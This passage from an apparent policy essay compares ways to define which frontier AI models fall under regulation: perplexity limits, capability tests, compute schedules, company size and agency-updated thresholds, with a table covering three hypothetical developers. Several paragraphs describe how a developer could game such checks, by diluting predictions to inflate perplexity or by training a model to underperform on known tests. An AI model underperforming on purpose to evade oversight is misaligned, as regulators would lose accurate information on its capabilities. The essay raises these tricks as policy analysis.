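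OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a measure. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The yardstick, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

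perplexity = e^L, where L = average of −ln p over all tokens

L is the loss in scaling laws. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for any model whose developer lacks the required safeguards.

Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It falls smoothly, developers can forecast it from small test runs, and it doesn't require agreement on a set of test questions. Unlike a FLOP count, it also reflects improvements in pre-training methods.

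Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

In his comparison of OpenAI's models, such a limit, set between GPT-4.5 and o3, would have held back GPT-4.5, the weaker model on Anthropic's capability index, and let o3 through. A company that reached the limit could keep improving its models with reinforcement learning, so the objections about missing capabilities and about incentives are the same objection.

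This rule is easy to game because developers benefit when their models look worse. A developer could mix its model's predictions equally with random guesses among all possible tokens. This would cut the probability of each correct token by about half and roughly double perplexity. The model's best guess would stay the same, and the developer could switch the mixing off for its own use. An auditor could prevent this particular trick by testing the original parameters, but would need access to them.

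Sets of tests capture the effect of reinforcement learning, but developers can game those too, by training a model to do badly on questions they know. Lifland and colleagues would use a combined measure such as Epoch AI's capability index and keep some of the tests private. For AI that does AI research, they suggest a rule that requires no tests, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That date is easy to check unless a company presents its newest model as a minor update of an old one.

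A capability rule exempts large models that lack dangerous capabilities and covers small, efficient and distilled models that have them. It also makes the developers of those models pay for testing before anyone knows whether the law applies to them, and it gives regulators no warning of a training run. Capability therefore works better as a second filter applied after compute, as Heim and Koessler argue and as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends in its comments to California's working group on frontier models.

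### Letting an agency update the definition

A legislature can tell an agency to revisit the choice among these options over time instead of making it once itself. LawAI recommends that the law state its purpose, require periodic reviews, and assign updates to a body with enough information and expertise. The EU does most of this.

The FRONTIER Act requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary may only increase them, yet must set each one at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. An Under Secretary who concluded that dangerous models now took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could publish the finding but could not lower the threshold to that level.

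Such a rule would let small firms plan without fearing that an agency would extend its own reach, and investors would know that only Congress could bring those firms under regulation. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, so California couldn't fill the gap. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in the two years between reviews.

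Anthropic's June framework has an agency review the criteria at least once a year, without specifying whether to tighten or loosen them. The company's leaked draft bill is more rigid in other respects. It never lets the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, which Hashim (2026) criticizes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

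If an agency can change the definition, companies will try to game it by influencing the agency instead of adjusting their training runs. They supply most of the data the agency would use to decide, and they have the money to contest every change. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons, as the FRONTIER Act does, helps limit this influence.

### The same three developers

The search company has $20 billion in revenue and trained its largest model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up has $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The non-profit institute trained its model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on donated computing time and published the weights.

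| Rule | Search company | Start-up | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws as they stand | Out | In, light duties | In, probably light duties |
| Lower number and size test (Anthropic's figures) | In if it earns over $500m from AI or spends over $1bn a year on AI research | Out unless it spends over $1bn a year | Out unless it spends over $1bn a year |
| Schedule (10²⁶ in October 2023, rising 30% a year) | Out | Out | Out |
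| Relative to the largest run (a tenth of Grok 4) | In | In | In |
| Company (the FRONTIER Act's "large" test without the 10²⁶ gate) | In if it has spent $1bn on AI in three years | In if it has earned over $50m and spent $1bn in three years | Probably out, as donated computing may not count |
| Measured capability | In if its model scores above the limit | In if its model scores above the limit | In if its model scores above the limit |
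| Agency may only raise 10²⁶ | Out for good, unless it trains a larger model | In until the threshold passes 1.5 × 10²⁶ | In until the threshold passes 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The relative threshold is the only one that certainly covers all three, but this depends on the size of the largest training run, Grok 4. If the largest run were 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would no longer cover the search company, and at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP it would cover none of the three.

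Anthropic's rule nearly reverses the result of the state laws. It covers the company best able to pay for audits and exempts the two least able to afford them. This seems right for the start-up, because the rule will cover it once it grows large enough. But the institute may never grow, and it is the only one of the three that cannot withdraw its model after a mistake. A size test suits expensive duties. Publishing test results before releasing the weights costs much less than an audit, so a law could require it of every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP and require audits only of the wealthy ones.
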